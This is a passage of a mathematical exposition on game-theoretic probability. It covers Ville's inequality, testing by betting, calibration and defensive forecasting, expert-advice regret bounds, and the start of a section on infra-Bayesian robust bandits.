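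The probability is at most ε for every T, and the inequality follows as T grows. For example, a bettor who starts with 1 and stakes everything on heads at each toss of a fair coin has 1,024 after ten heads in a row. This happens with probability exactly 1/1,024, so the bound cannot be lower in general.

Ville also proved a converse, that for any event with probability below ε, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies its capital by 1/ε if the event happens. So where a distribution exists, becoming rich without risking debt is equivalent to seeing an improbable event happen.

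Part of the argument doesn't need a distribution. If a strategy turns 1 into 1/ε on certain paths, the same strategy with all stakes multiplied by ε turns ε into 1 on those paths. A ticket that pays 1 on those paths therefore costs at most ε.

### The strong law of large numbers

In the usual strong law, the average of many outcomes tends to the average of their expected values with probability 1. In the game-theoretic version, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and makes its capital tend to infinity on every path where the average of xₜ − pₜ does not tend to zero.

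The proof begins with a Skeptic who always buys λ tickets per unit of capital, where λ lies between −1/2 and 1/2. Each round then multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(xₜ − pₜ). This is at least 1/2, so the capital stays positive. For every u ≥ −1/2,

ln(1 + u) ≥ u − u².

The two sides are equal at u = 0, and their difference has the derivative u(1 + 2u)/(1 + u), which has the same sign as u when u is above −1/2. Now put u = λ(xₜ − pₜ), so that u² is at most λ². If A is the average of xₜ − pₜ over the first T rounds, adding up the logarithms gives

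ln C_T ≥ λTA − λ²T.

For a positive λ, the right-hand side is at least λ²T whenever A is at least 2λ. If this happens at infinitely many times T, the capital is unbounded. The same bound holds for a negative λ whenever A is at most 2λ.

Skeptic doesn't know in advance how far the average will stray, or in which direction, so it splits its initial capital among accounts with different values of λ. It puts 1/4 into each of the accounts with λ = 1/2 and λ = −1/2, 1/8 into each of those with λ = 1/4 and λ = −1/4, and so on. If the average does not tend to zero, one of these accounts grows without limit. The others cannot go into debt, so Skeptic's total capital also grows without limit. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) states more generally that a weighted sum of nonnegative capital processes wins whenever one of them does.

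The total might still swing up and down forever. To prevent this, Skeptic sets aside 1 whenever its working capital reaches 2 and continues with the rest. The savings then tend to infinity, which completes the proof.

Ville had used a different strategy for coin tossing. After r ones in t tosses, the bettor stakes a fraction (r + 1)/(t + 2) of the capital on a one and the rest on a zero. This is a Bayesian mixture over all possible biases of the coin. If the bettor's capital remains bounded with this strategy, the difference between the frequency of ones and their true chance shrinks at least as fast as √(ln t/t).

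For comparison, suppose that Forecaster always announces 0.5 and that 600 of 1,000 outcomes are 1.

| Strategy | Skeptic's capital at the end |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | 109 |
| λ = 0.4, the best fixed λ in hindsight | 556 million |
| Mixture over ±1/2, ±1/4, ±1/8, … | 41 million |
| Ville's strategy | 22 million |

These figures do not depend on the order of the outcomes or on how they arose. The strong law likewise holds for each sequence of outcomes, with no probability measure over sequences. Reality may respond to Skeptic's bets, and Forecaster may set prices by any method. The usual strong law follows if a distribution exists and the prices are its conditional expectations. Ville's inequality then implies that Skeptic's capital becomes infinite with probability zero, so the average tends to zero with probability 1.

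The theorem ensures that Skeptic becomes infinitely rich if Reality violates the law of large numbers. Reality can still violate it, so Cournot's principle is needed to conclude that this won't happen. Convergence of the average also doesn't show that the prices are good. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026), which applies the theory to experiments in quantum physics, notes that Skeptic's capital may diverge even if the frequencies converge. For example, if the price is always 0.5 and the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, the average outcome converges to 0.5, but a Skeptic who notices the pattern can double its money in every round.

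### Ville, von Mises and Wald

The documented origins of this theory lie in a dispute about randomness, not in Wald's decision theory. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed to define probability as a limiting frequency in what he called a collective. This is an infinite sequence of outcomes in which the frequency tends to a limit, and the limit is the same in any subsequence that a gambler could select by looking only at earlier outcomes. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is not a collective, because selecting every second term changes the frequency of 1s from 1/2 to 0 or 1.

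If every possible selection rule is allowed, no sequence qualifies, since some rule will select only ones. *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), a translation of an account Ville wrote in 1955, describes how Wald removed this contradiction by allowing only a countable set of rules, such as those that can be stated in a given formal language. Suitable sequences exist for any such set.

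Wald presented this result in February 1935 at Karl Menger's mathematics seminar in Vienna, two weeks after Karl Popper had spoken there on collectives. Ville spent that academic year in Vienna on a scholarship and took part in the seminar (Shafer, *The education of Jean André Ville*, 2009). In an interview that Crépel published in *Jean Ville's recollections, in 1984 and 1985, concerning his work on martingales* (2009), Ville recalled thinking "Too bad for me" when Wald announced that Maurice Fréchet, Ville's supervisor in Paris, could be told that the matter was finished.

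But Ville showed that for any countable set of rules, some sequence passes all of Wald's tests even though its frequency of ones approaches 1/2 only from above. A fair coin has probability zero of producing such a sequence. Tests of limiting frequency can fail to detect this behaviour because they measure only the average gain per round. Suppose the lead of ones over zeros never becomes negative and grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of rounds. The winnings of a gambler who bets one unit on a one in every round, at even odds, then grow without limit, although the average gain per round tends to zero.

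Ville therefore let the gambler vary the stakes as well as choose the rounds, and he named the resulting strategies martingales, after an old word for gambling systems. In his thesis, defended in March 1939, he showed that for every event of probability zero, some strategy makes the gambler infinitely rich if the event happens. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), Ville's work refuted the claim that collectives could be a foundation for probability. It also inspired the American mathematician Joseph Doob, who dropped the betting and defined a martingale as a sequence of random variables whose expected next value equals the present one.

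Wald's part in this history was therefore to repair von Mises's definition, and Ville criticized the repaired version. Ville published his first notes on martingales in 1936, three years before Wald's first paper on decision theory.

The minimax theorem is a second link between Ville's work and Wald's. In 1936–37 Ville wrote up Borel's lectures on games and added a new proof of von Neumann's theorem. Like the proof sketched for Wald's game, it used convex sets. Von Neumann had used fixed points, and he later credited Ville with discovering the connection to convex sets. But Ville had already developed martingales by then, while working on the problem of collectives. Shafer and Vovk name Ville's work as their starting point, along with Philip Dawid's proposal in the 1980s to judge forecasts only by the prices announced and the outcomes that followed. Their theory resembles Wald's in form but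 did not develop from it.

### Upper and lower expectation

Pascal could set an exact price for Paul's chances because every round had known odds. If Forecaster prices fewer bets, Skeptic may be unable to reproduce a payoff exactly. The upper expectation of a payoff f, written Ē(f), is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can end with at least f on every path without going into debt. If f lies between 0 and 1, its lower expectation is 1 − Ē(1 − f), the highest price at which Skeptic can buy f without risking a loss. When f pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, its upper and lower expectations are the event's upper and lower probabilities.

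Suppose that x is the fraction of tomorrow during which it rains, and that Forecaster sells tickets that pay x at a price of 0.3 each and offers no other bets. The upper probability that it rains for at least half the day is then 0.6. If Skeptic starts with 0.6 and buys two tickets, it ends with 0.6 + 2(x − 0.3) = 2x, which is never negative and is at least 1 if x is 1/2 or more. No smaller starting capital c is enough. If Skeptic buys M tickets, it needs c − 0.3M ≥ 0 in case x is 0 and c + 0.2M ≥ 1 in case x is 1/2. Adding twice the first inequality to three times the second gives 5c ≥ 3, so c must be at least 0.6.

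The lower probability is 0. If Reality chooses x = 0.3, it rains for less than half the day and all bets break even, so a Skeptic who wants to be sure of having 1 in that case must start with 1. The upper and lower probabilities are equal if Forecaster also prices the event itself. For example, if a ticket that pays 1 when it rains for at least half the day costs 0.2, both are 0.2. They are also equal if x can only be 0 or 1, because the ticket on x is then a ticket on the event, which has probability 0.3.

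The gap between upper and lower probability is widest before Forecaster has announced any price, when rain tomorrow has upper probability 1 and lower probability 0. But even in this game, the average of xₜ − pₜ tends to zero with lower probability 1.

The same bounds follow from the set of all distributions of x with a mean of 0.3. The highest probability that any of them gives to "at least half the day" is 0.6, which comes from putting 0.6 on x = 1/2 and 0.4 on x = 0. The lowest is 0, which comes, for example, from putting all the probability on x = 0.3.

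*Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) describes the general one-to-one correspondence, for finitely many outcomes, between upper expectations for one round and closed convex sets of probability distributions, called credal sets. The upper expectation Ē(f) of a payoff f is the largest expected value of f under any distribution in the set. The set can be recovered from the upper expectation by taking all distributions under which every payoff's expected value is at most its upper expectation. For this correspondence to hold, an upper expectation must leave constants unchanged, never fall when the payoff rises, scale with positive multiples of the payoff, and satisfy Ē(f + g) ≤ Ē(f) + Ē(g).

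In betting terms, the stallholder's interval of 0.3 to 0.6 for the chance of rain therefore means that Forecaster sells rain tickets at 0.6 and buys them at 0.3. Without the tent, the stallholder loses 6 if it rains and nothing if it is sunny. To cover that loss, Skeptic needs six tickets at 0.6 each, for a total of 3.6, which equals the largest expected loss found earlier.

Over several rounds, Skeptic can work backwards like Pascal. Suppose the same prices apply on two days, and Skeptic wants a payoff of 1 if it rains on exactly one of them. If the first day is rainy, Skeptic then needs 0.7 to buy a payoff of 1 for sun on the second. If the first day is sunny, it needs 0.6 to buy a payoff of 1 for rain. Skeptic must therefore start with 0.6, plus 0.06 to buy the extra 0.1 it needs if the first day is rainy, for a total of 0.66. If the chance of rain were an unknown constant q between 0.3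 and 0.6, the probability of exactly one rainy day would be 2q(1 − q), which is at most 0.5. The betting game gives a higher figure because it allows the chance of rain to change from day to day and to depend on the weather so far.

Finding the upper expectation of a payoff that depends on infinitely many rounds requires taking a limit. T'Joens and colleagues prove that if a decreasing sequence of payoffs each depend on finitely many rounds, their upper expectations converge to the upper expectation of the limiting payoff. For instance, the upper probability of no rain in the first n days is 0.7ⁿ, so the upper probability that it never rains is 0.

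### Testing by betting

Skeptic's capital can also measure evidence in statistics. In testing by betting, the hypothesis under test supplies Forecaster's probabilities, and the data are Reality's moves. An e-value is the nonnegative payoff of a bet priced at 1 or less under the hypothesis, so its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and the experimenter rejects the hypothesis when the capital reaches 20, then by Ville's inequality the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5 per cent.

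This holds however long the experiment continues and whenever the experimenter stops. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level does not have this property. An experimenter who repeats it after every toss of a fair coin is certain to eventually reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

When there is a single rival hypothesis, a natural bet makes the capital equal to the ratio of the data's probability under the rival to its probability under the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis gives rain a chance of 0.3 and the rival gives it 0.6, the capital doubles on each rainy day and falls to 4/7 of its value on each sunny day. Five rainy days therefore turn a capital of 1 into 32. Ville told Crépel that a martingale is such a ratio. Wald's sequential test of 1943 also monitors this ratio, though he and Ville reached it by different routes.

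*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains how evidence accumulates across studies. Suppose a first team obtains an e-value of 5, and a second team collects new, independent data because the result looks promising. If the second team obtains an e-value of 6, the combined e-value is 30. Multiplying is valid because the second team in effect bets the first team's winnings. If the hypothesis includes many distributions, a separate betting game is played against each one, all on the same data. The evidence against the whole hypothesis is the smallest capital across these games. The upper expectation of this smallest capital over the set of distributions is therefore at most 1.

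*Axioms for validity* (2026) examines which bets a bookmaker who believes the hypothesis would accept. Under one of its axioms, a bookmaker who will be willing to take a bet tomorrow, whatever they learn by then, must also be willing to take it today. The condition on e-values then describes a risk-neutral bookmaker, and other attitudes to risk lead to other standards of evidence.

The method can also estimate an average. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how well a language model performs on a set of questions. For each candidate score m, a bettor multiplies its capital at each step by 1 + λ(estimate − m), which is the bet from the proof of the strong law with a constant price of m. An evaluator can discard m once the capital against it reaches 20, and the probability of ever discarding the true score is at most 5 per cent. But the bets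 must be smaller if the evaluator is very unlikely to ask some of the questions.

The freedom to stop at any time makes a betting test less sensitive than a conventional test with a fixed sample size. Suppose 60 of 100 tosses come up heads. A fair coin gives at least this many heads with a probability of 2.8 per cent, so a conventional one-sided test rejects fairness at the 5 per cent level. Ville's strategy ends with a capital of 0.91, a slight loss. Even the best fixed λ, chosen in hindsight, yields only 7.5, short of the 20 needed to reject. An experimenter who can fix the sample size in advance and keep to it may therefore prefer the conventional test. The result also depends on how the bettor divides the initial capital among strategies, which is the subject of *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026).

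### Is this only martingale theory?

One objection is that game-theoretic probability merely restates Doob's martingale theory in the language of gambling. Ville's inequality is a standard result about martingales, and the proof of the strong law uses familiar tools. Shafer and Vovk concede that their proofs sometimes differ little from the standard ones. If one distribution prices every payoff, Ville's inequality and its converse also imply that the two theories agree on which events are improbable.

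They reply that the theorems apply more widely. Doob's theory starts with a probability measure over all paths, which implies a price after every possible history. The betting theory needs only the prices that Forecaster announces. It allows experimenters, investors or other outsiders to influence what happens next, even if nobody has a probability model of their behaviour. The measure-theoretic laws follow as special cases of the betting laws, but deriving the betting laws from them would require a measure that may not exist.

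The standard theory arguably recovers much of the extra generality, because its strong law holds under every distribution compatible with the announced prices. But the betting proof also supplies a strategy that anyone can apply to a single record. After 1,000 daily forecasts, an auditor can compute Skeptic's capital from the prices and outcomes, without knowing what the forecaster would have announced if the weather had been different.

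## Can forecasts pass their tests when reality plays against the forecaster?

In the betting game, Skeptic tests the prices that Forecaster sets. Forecaster can try to choose prices that will pass a given test whatever Reality does. For many tests such prices exist, even if Reality knows Forecaster's method.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast value. Let y be 1 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry day. Each value p that the forecaster has used contributes the absolute value of the sum of y − p over the days with that forecast, and the calibration error is the total of these contributions. For a calibrated forecaster, the error per day tends to zero.

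*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses an example in which it rains every second day for 1,000 days to show that this is a weak requirement.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 before rain, 0 before a dry day | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 before rain, 0.1 before a dry day | 100 | 0.01 |

Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are much more useful here than a constant forecast of 0.5, which misses the pattern, even though the constant forecast is calibrated and the others are not.

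### A Reality that knows the forecast

Oakes and Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence. In Dawid's example, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. All days with the same forecast then have the same weather, so their errors cannot cancel. Each day adds at least 1/2 to the calibration error, so the total is at least 500 after 1,000 days.

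Reality can do this without seeing the forecast. If the forecaster is deterministic and Reality knows its method, Reality can predict the next forecast, as a player in matching pennies can predict the next move of such an opponent.

### Randomized forecasts

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Reality may know the method and all past forecasts, but it must choose each outcome without knowing the forecaster's current random draw.

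Their later survey gives a short proof from the minimax theorem. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, so that the game over T days is finite. Suppose Reality had to announce its mixed strategy first. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the past, and round it to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2k) per day to the calibration error. The rest is luck. If the forecaster uses a value n times, the number of rainy days on those occasions differs from its expected value by at most √n/2 on average. Adding this up over the k + 1 values gives

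expected calibration error ≤ T/(2k) + √((k + 1)T)/2.

By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a randomized strategy with the same bound even if Reality announces nothing. The best k is close to the cube root of T, and the bound then grows as T^(2/3). For a million days and k = 100, the bound is about 10,000, or 0.01 per day. Dawid's Reality would force an error of at least 500,000 on a deterministic forecaster over the same period.

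The best possible rate is still unknown. According to *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026), the best lower bound is of order T^0.54389, and Dagan and colleagues reduced the upper bound to slightly below T^(2/3) in 2025. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) avoids random draws by letting the forecaster announce a short interval instead of a single probability.

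### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), kept the forecasts deterministic and restricted the test instead. Before Forecaster sets a price, Skeptic must announce the number of tickets, S(p), it will buy at every possible price p. S(p) must be continuous in p, so a tiny change in the price cannot cause a jump in the number of tickets. Forecaster then announces p, Reality announces y, and Skeptic gains S(p)(y − p).

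The theorem states that Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from ever growing, whatever Reality does. Forecaster chooses the price as follows.

- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive for every p, announce 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
- If S(p) is negative for every p, announce 0. Skeptic then gives away tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

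By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere in between. The three cases therefore cover every continuous S, and Skeptic cannot gain in any of them.

For example, suppose Skeptic will buy 3 tickets at a price of 0.5 and sell 2 at a price of 0.6, and that the stake changes linearly between these prices. The stake is zero at 0.56, so Forecaster announces 0.56. At 0.52, Skeptic would have bought 2 tickets and gained 0.96 if it rained. At 0.58, Skeptic would have sold 1 ticket and gained 0.58 if it stayed dry. Without a formula for the zero, Forecaster can repeatedly halve the interval that contains it. Ten halvings locate it to within 0.001.

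Unlike Foster and Vohra's forecaster, this one can reveal its price before Reality chooses the weather, because Skeptic cannot gain from either outcome.

### The choice of Skeptic

The theorem holds for every continuous Skeptic, so the quality of the forecasts depends on what Skeptic tests. Suppose Skeptic checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that Forecaster can pass this test by announcing 0 on the first day and the previous day's weather on each later day. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than 1, but if the weather alternates and the first day is rainy, every forecast is wrong.

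A Skeptic who tests calibration has to look at different forecasts separately. One way is to use eleven overlapping tests, centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Each test gives a forecast a weight of 1 if it is exactly at the centre, falling in a straight line to 0 at the centres of the neighbouring tests. A forecast of 0.56 has weight 0.4 in the test at 0.5 and weight 0.6 in the test at 0.6. Let wⱼ(p) be the weight of forecast p in test j, and let Rⱼ be the sum of wⱼ(p)(y − p) over all past days. If Rⱼ is positive, it has rained more often than the forecasts near that centre implied. Skeptic's stake is

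S(p) = Σ Rⱼwⱼ(p).

The stakes in the example above arise if Rⱼ is 3 for the test at 0.5 and −2 for the test at 0.6.

To see what Forecaster achieves, consider the sum of the squares of the Rⱼ. In each round, it changes by

2S(p)(y − p) + (y − p)² Σ wⱼ(p)².

The first term is never positive, because Forecaster prevents Skeptic from gaining. The second is at most 1, because the weights of any forecast add up to 1. After T days, the sum of squares is therefore at most T, so no Rⱼ is larger than √T in size. If the other Rⱼ in the example are zero, the sum of squares starts at 13. With a price of 0.56, it rises to 13.10 if it rains and 13.16 if it doesn't. With a price of 0.5, rain would raise it to 16.25. The same argument proves that regret-matching keeps regret low.

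After 10,000 days, each Rⱼ is between −100 and 100. If the forecasts near 0.3 have a total weight of 2,000, the weighted frequency of rain on those days is within 100/2,000 = 0.05 of the weighted average forecast.

Forecaster can also calculate the stake without listing the tests. If K(p, p′) = Σ wⱼ(p)wⱼ(p′), the stake is the sum of K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all past days i. The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are, so each past error counts most when p is close to that day's forecast. A simple formula for K can represent infinitely many tests. The tests may also use other information, such as air pressure, and Forecaster can pass several groups of tests at once by adding their kernels.

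Vovk and colleagues tried a bell-shaped kernel on computer-generated data. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the defensive forecasts nearly matched those of the rule (r + 1)/(t + 2), which Ville's bettor used. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, whereas the simple rule still gives about 0.25 after the last zero. During the ones, the defensive forecasts rose again but paused for a while near 0.5. Forecaster had passed its tests near 0.5 during the coin tosses, so its record there gave little reason to change the forecast.

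### Why the counterexample no longer works

A discontinuous Skeptic can exploit Dawid's example by buying one ticket when the price is below 1/2 and selling one otherwise. This Skeptic gains at least 1/2 in every round, and its stake is never zero. If the stake instead falls in a straight line from 1 at a price of 0.499 to −1 at 0.501, it is zero at 0.5, so Forecaster announces 0.5 and Skeptic gains nothing.

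The eleven tests force Forecaster's prices to gather around 0.5. All forecasts with positive weight in the test at 0.4 are below 1/2, so rain follows every one of them and each error is more than 1/2. Since the weighted errors add up to at most √T, the total weight of these forecasts is less than 2√T. The same limit holds for every other test except the one at 0.5. After a million days, at least 98 per cent of the weight is therefore in the test at 0.5, where rainy and dry days nearly balance. Someone who rounds the forecasts would see a forecast of 50 per cent and rain on about half the days, although someone who could read them to unlimited precision would notice that it rains only when they are below 1/2.

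This weaker property is called smooth calibration. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of Σ f(p)(y − p) over all functions f whose values and slopes lie between −1 and 1. Foster and Hart prove in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall* (2015) that deterministic forecasters can guarantee smooth calibration even if Reality sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

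Ji and Gu proved that the minimax smooth calibration error is of order √T. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove the lower bound, because a forecaster can keep the error far below √T by making its forecasts slightly too high or too low to offset past errors. Ji and Gu's Reality therefore makes rain more likely when there has been more rain than forecast, and less likely when there has been less. A forecaster who offsets past errors then makes its high forecasts too high and its low forecasts too low, which a smooth test detects. If the accumulated error nevertheless reaches √T/3, Reality repeats the same weather until the end so that the error cannot shrink.

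Randomized calibration is closely related to the continuous kind. Forecaster can find the defensive price 0.56 and then announce 0.5 with probability 0.4 or 0.6 with probability 0.6. These probabilities are the weights of 0.56 in the two tests. Apart from the rounding, a sharp test of the announced forecasts is therefore, on average, a smooth test of the hidden price. Perdomo and Recht use this method to obtain the T^(2/3) rate again. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows more generally that smoothing Skeptic's stakes turns the continuous method into the randomized one.

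### A second proof of the expert bounds

Defensive forecasting also provides a new proof of the regret bounds for expert advice. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, keep track of

Q = the average over N experts of exp(η × (learner's total loss − expert's total loss)).

Q starts at 1. If the learner can keep it from rising, the N terms never add up to more than N, so no single term exceeds N. Taking logarithms gives

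regret ≤ (ln N)/η.

The learner therefore needs a prediction p for which Q does not rise, whether the outcome is 0 or 1. Let G₁(p) be the factor by which Q changes if the outcome is 1, and G₀(p) the factor if it is 0. The proof requires that

pG₁(p) + (1 − p)G₀(p) ≤ 1 for every p.

Q would therefore not rise on average if the outcome were 1 with probability p. A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale.

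By continuity, either G₁ and G₀ are equal at some p, or one is larger than the other for every p. If they are equal at some p, the learner predicts that p, and by the inequality both are at most 1. If G₁ is always larger, the learner predicts 1. The inequality then gives G₁(1) ≤ 1, and G₀(1) is smaller. If G₀ is always larger, the learner predicts 0, and the same argument bounds both by 1.

For squared loss, the inequality holds when η is at most 2. Suppose an expert predicts f and the outcome is 1 with probability p. The learner's loss minus the expert's then has a mean of −(p − f)², and its two possible values are 2|p − f| apart. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the expected factor for this expert is at most

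−η(p − f)² + η²(p − f)²/2,

which is zero or less if η ≤ 2. Averaging over the experts preserves the inequality, so the regret is at most (ln N)/2.

The method often makes the same predictions as the aggregating algorithm. In the earlier example, two experts predicted 0 and 1 and had 90 and 10 per cent of the weight. Setting G₁(p) = G₀(p) with η = 2 again gives p = 0.146, and Q then falls by about 5 per cent whatever the outcome.

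With log loss and η = 1, each expert's term is the probability the expert gave to the data divided by the probability the learner gave. This ratio is the capital of a Skeptic who bets against the learner's prices, using the expert as the rival hypothesis. Q is then the capital of a Skeptic who divides its money equally among N such bets. The learner has low regret because none of these bets can make much money against its forecasts.

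Chernov and colleagues also allow experts whose advice depends on what the learner is about to predict. For example, an expert might always predict the midpoint between the learner's prediction and 1. If the advice is a continuous function of the learner's prediction, the proof hardly changes and the regret bound stays the same.

### Perdomo and Recht's defence

Perdomo and Recht argue that a forecaster can do well on a stated measure just by recording past errors and choosing forecasts that correct them, without insight into the future. They derive several guarantees this way, including ones for calibration and expert advice, with short proofs.

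One of their results turns forecasts into decisions. In each round, the learner takes the action that would be best if the forecast were the true chance of rain. Skeptic tests whether the learner's total loss is close to the loss expected under the forecasts, and runs the same test for each fixed action. If the forecasts pass, the learner can compare actions as though the forecasts were true. By that comparison, its own actions are at least as good as any fixed action, so its regret is low. Over T rounds, the regret is at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most that the outcome can change the loss from any action. The proof requires the outcome's effect on the learner's loss to vary continuously with the forecast. For squared loss and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 89. This is weaker than the bounds designed for squared loss, but the same forecasts can serve several people with different losses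 if Skeptic tests for all of them.

Perdomo and Recht give an example of a poor test. Suppose a forecaster must name an amount of rain each day, and passes if the actual rainfall is no higher than that amount on 90 per cent of days. It can pass without looking at the weather by naming the largest possible amount on nine days out of ten and the smallest on the tenth. They conclude that such algorithms are useful only when the baseline or test is meaningful, which no algorithm can guarantee.

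With better tests, the method can work well in practice. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) combine many simple predictors into one forecast. Their Skeptic tests whether the forecast errors are correlated with any simple predictor or with the forecasts themselves. Forecasts that pass both tests have a squared loss nearly as low as the best weighted combination of the predictors, on every sequence. They deliberately do not test for full calibration, because known lower bounds imply that doing so would make learning too slow. Their method had the lowest loss on two of four real data sets and was close to the best on the other two. The competing methods each maintained 100 learners instead of one and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

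In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) extend the idea from single probabilities to whole distributions, such as a joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states. Their tests compare the data with what the forecasts imply, including correlations between pairs of states. The average discrepancy shrinks as 1/√T on every sequence.

### What does passing a test prove?

If a forecaster can pass a test against any Reality, passing is no evidence that the forecaster understands the weather. A 2003 theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, described in Foster and Vohra's survey, shows that a large class of tests cannot pass only informed forecasters. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing anyone who announces the true probabilities. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can randomize their forecasts so that they also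 have at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, whatever the weather does.

The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If Reality announced its mixed strategy, the forecaster could derive the true probabilities from it, announce them, and pass with the required probability. The theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't make it much harder to pass, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

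The theorem assumes that the forecaster has unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which some sequences contain a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster that doesn't know how Reality generates the data would have to factor the number to pass, which is probably infeasible. Passing would therefore be evidence that the forecaster has this knowledge, or at least remarkable computing power.

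Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test that compares them can identify the informed one within a fixed time. The test resembles a bet in which each forecaster's probabilities are the rival hypothesis to the other's. But if neither knows the true probabilities, the comparison can at most show which of them forecast better.

Passing a test is still valuable if the test measures something people need. A farmer who relies on a 30 per cent forecast of rain benefits if it rains on 30 per cent of such days, whatever method produced the forecast. But the guarantee concerns the record of forecasts and outcomes, and is of little help with questions outside it. Farina and Perdomo apply their method to a system whose hidden state changes according to one unknown matrix and produces observations through another. The forecasts match the means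 and correlations tested, but the method does not recover either matrix. An engineer who wanted to know how the system would behave after changing one of its parts would need a different kind of model.

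## What does an infra-Bayesian regret bound promise?

Regret bounds that assume realizability give no guarantee if none of the learner's hypotheses is true, and the learner may then do badly even in a very simple environment. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem with hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

### A learner that fails outside its class

Suppose a learner chooses in each round between X, which loses nothing, and Y, which loses 1. It then sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on the loss. Its hypotheses are stochastic bandits, in which each action has a fixed chance of producing a 1 and the rounds are independent. The learner plays Y until the observations first depart from the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, then plays X forever.

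This rule is foolish, yet it has low regret on every hypothesis, because independent draws soon break the pattern. If Y produces a 1 with probability p, the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays Y is at most

(2 − p)/(1 − p + p²),

which is never more than 2.2. The regret therefore stays below 2.2 even over a million rounds. But if the observations really do alternate, the learner plays Y in every round and loses 1,000 in 1,000 rounds, while X would have lost nothing.

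Adding a hypothesis that predicts the alternating sequence fixes only this case. The learner could still behave just as foolishly on any other sequence that all its hypotheses make very improbable. One such sequence has a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1). It follows a simple rule, but no hypothesis with finitely many states predicts it.

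A larger class may not help if the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If both players use such strategies, at least one of them faces an opponent that none of that player's hypotheses describes.

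### Hypotheses that leave things out

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020. Its hypotheses are robust models, which give each action a credal set of outcome distributions instead of a single distribution. The learner judges an action by its worst-case expectation, the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

In one robust model for the example above, X loses nothing, Y loses 1 and the observations may be anything. This model is true whether the observations alternate, mark the square-free numbers or follow no rule. Under it, Nature may choose the alternating sequence, so the foolish rule has a regret of T. A learner with low regret under this model therefore cannot follow that rule.

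Kosoy motivates worst-case expectation with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either color more highly if the ball comes from the first urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets would add up to $100 for either urn. If the chance of red in the second urn may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn has a worst-case expectation of $40, compared with $50 for the first. This explains the common preference but does not show that it is wise.

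### Robust bandits and maximin regret

In a robust bandit (an "imprecise bandit" in Kosoy's thesis), Nature first secretly picks a true hypothesis h* from the learner's class. Each round t then has four steps.

1. The learner picks an arm xₜ.
2. Nature picks a distribution from the credal set h*(xₜ).
3. Chance draws an outcome yₜ from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ), where r is a known function.

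Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward of arm x under any distribution in h*(x), and let V* be the largest v(x) over all arms. V* is the maximin value of the true hypothesis, and

maximin regret = T × V* − E[Σ r(xₜ, yₜ)].

A regret bound must hold for every h* in the class and for everything h* allows Nature to do. Nature may change its distribution from round to round and respond to the whole history, including the arm the learner has just picked. So in a game like matching pennies, where the learner needs to hide its move, each arm is a mixed strategy, and the random draw of the move is part of the outcome.

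Suppose the true hypothesis is that the stallholder's chance of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.6. As calculated earlier, V* is then −3.6, the worst case of going without the tent. If the chance of rain is 0.3 every day, going without the tent loses 1.8 a day, and the maximin regret over 1,000 days is −1,800.

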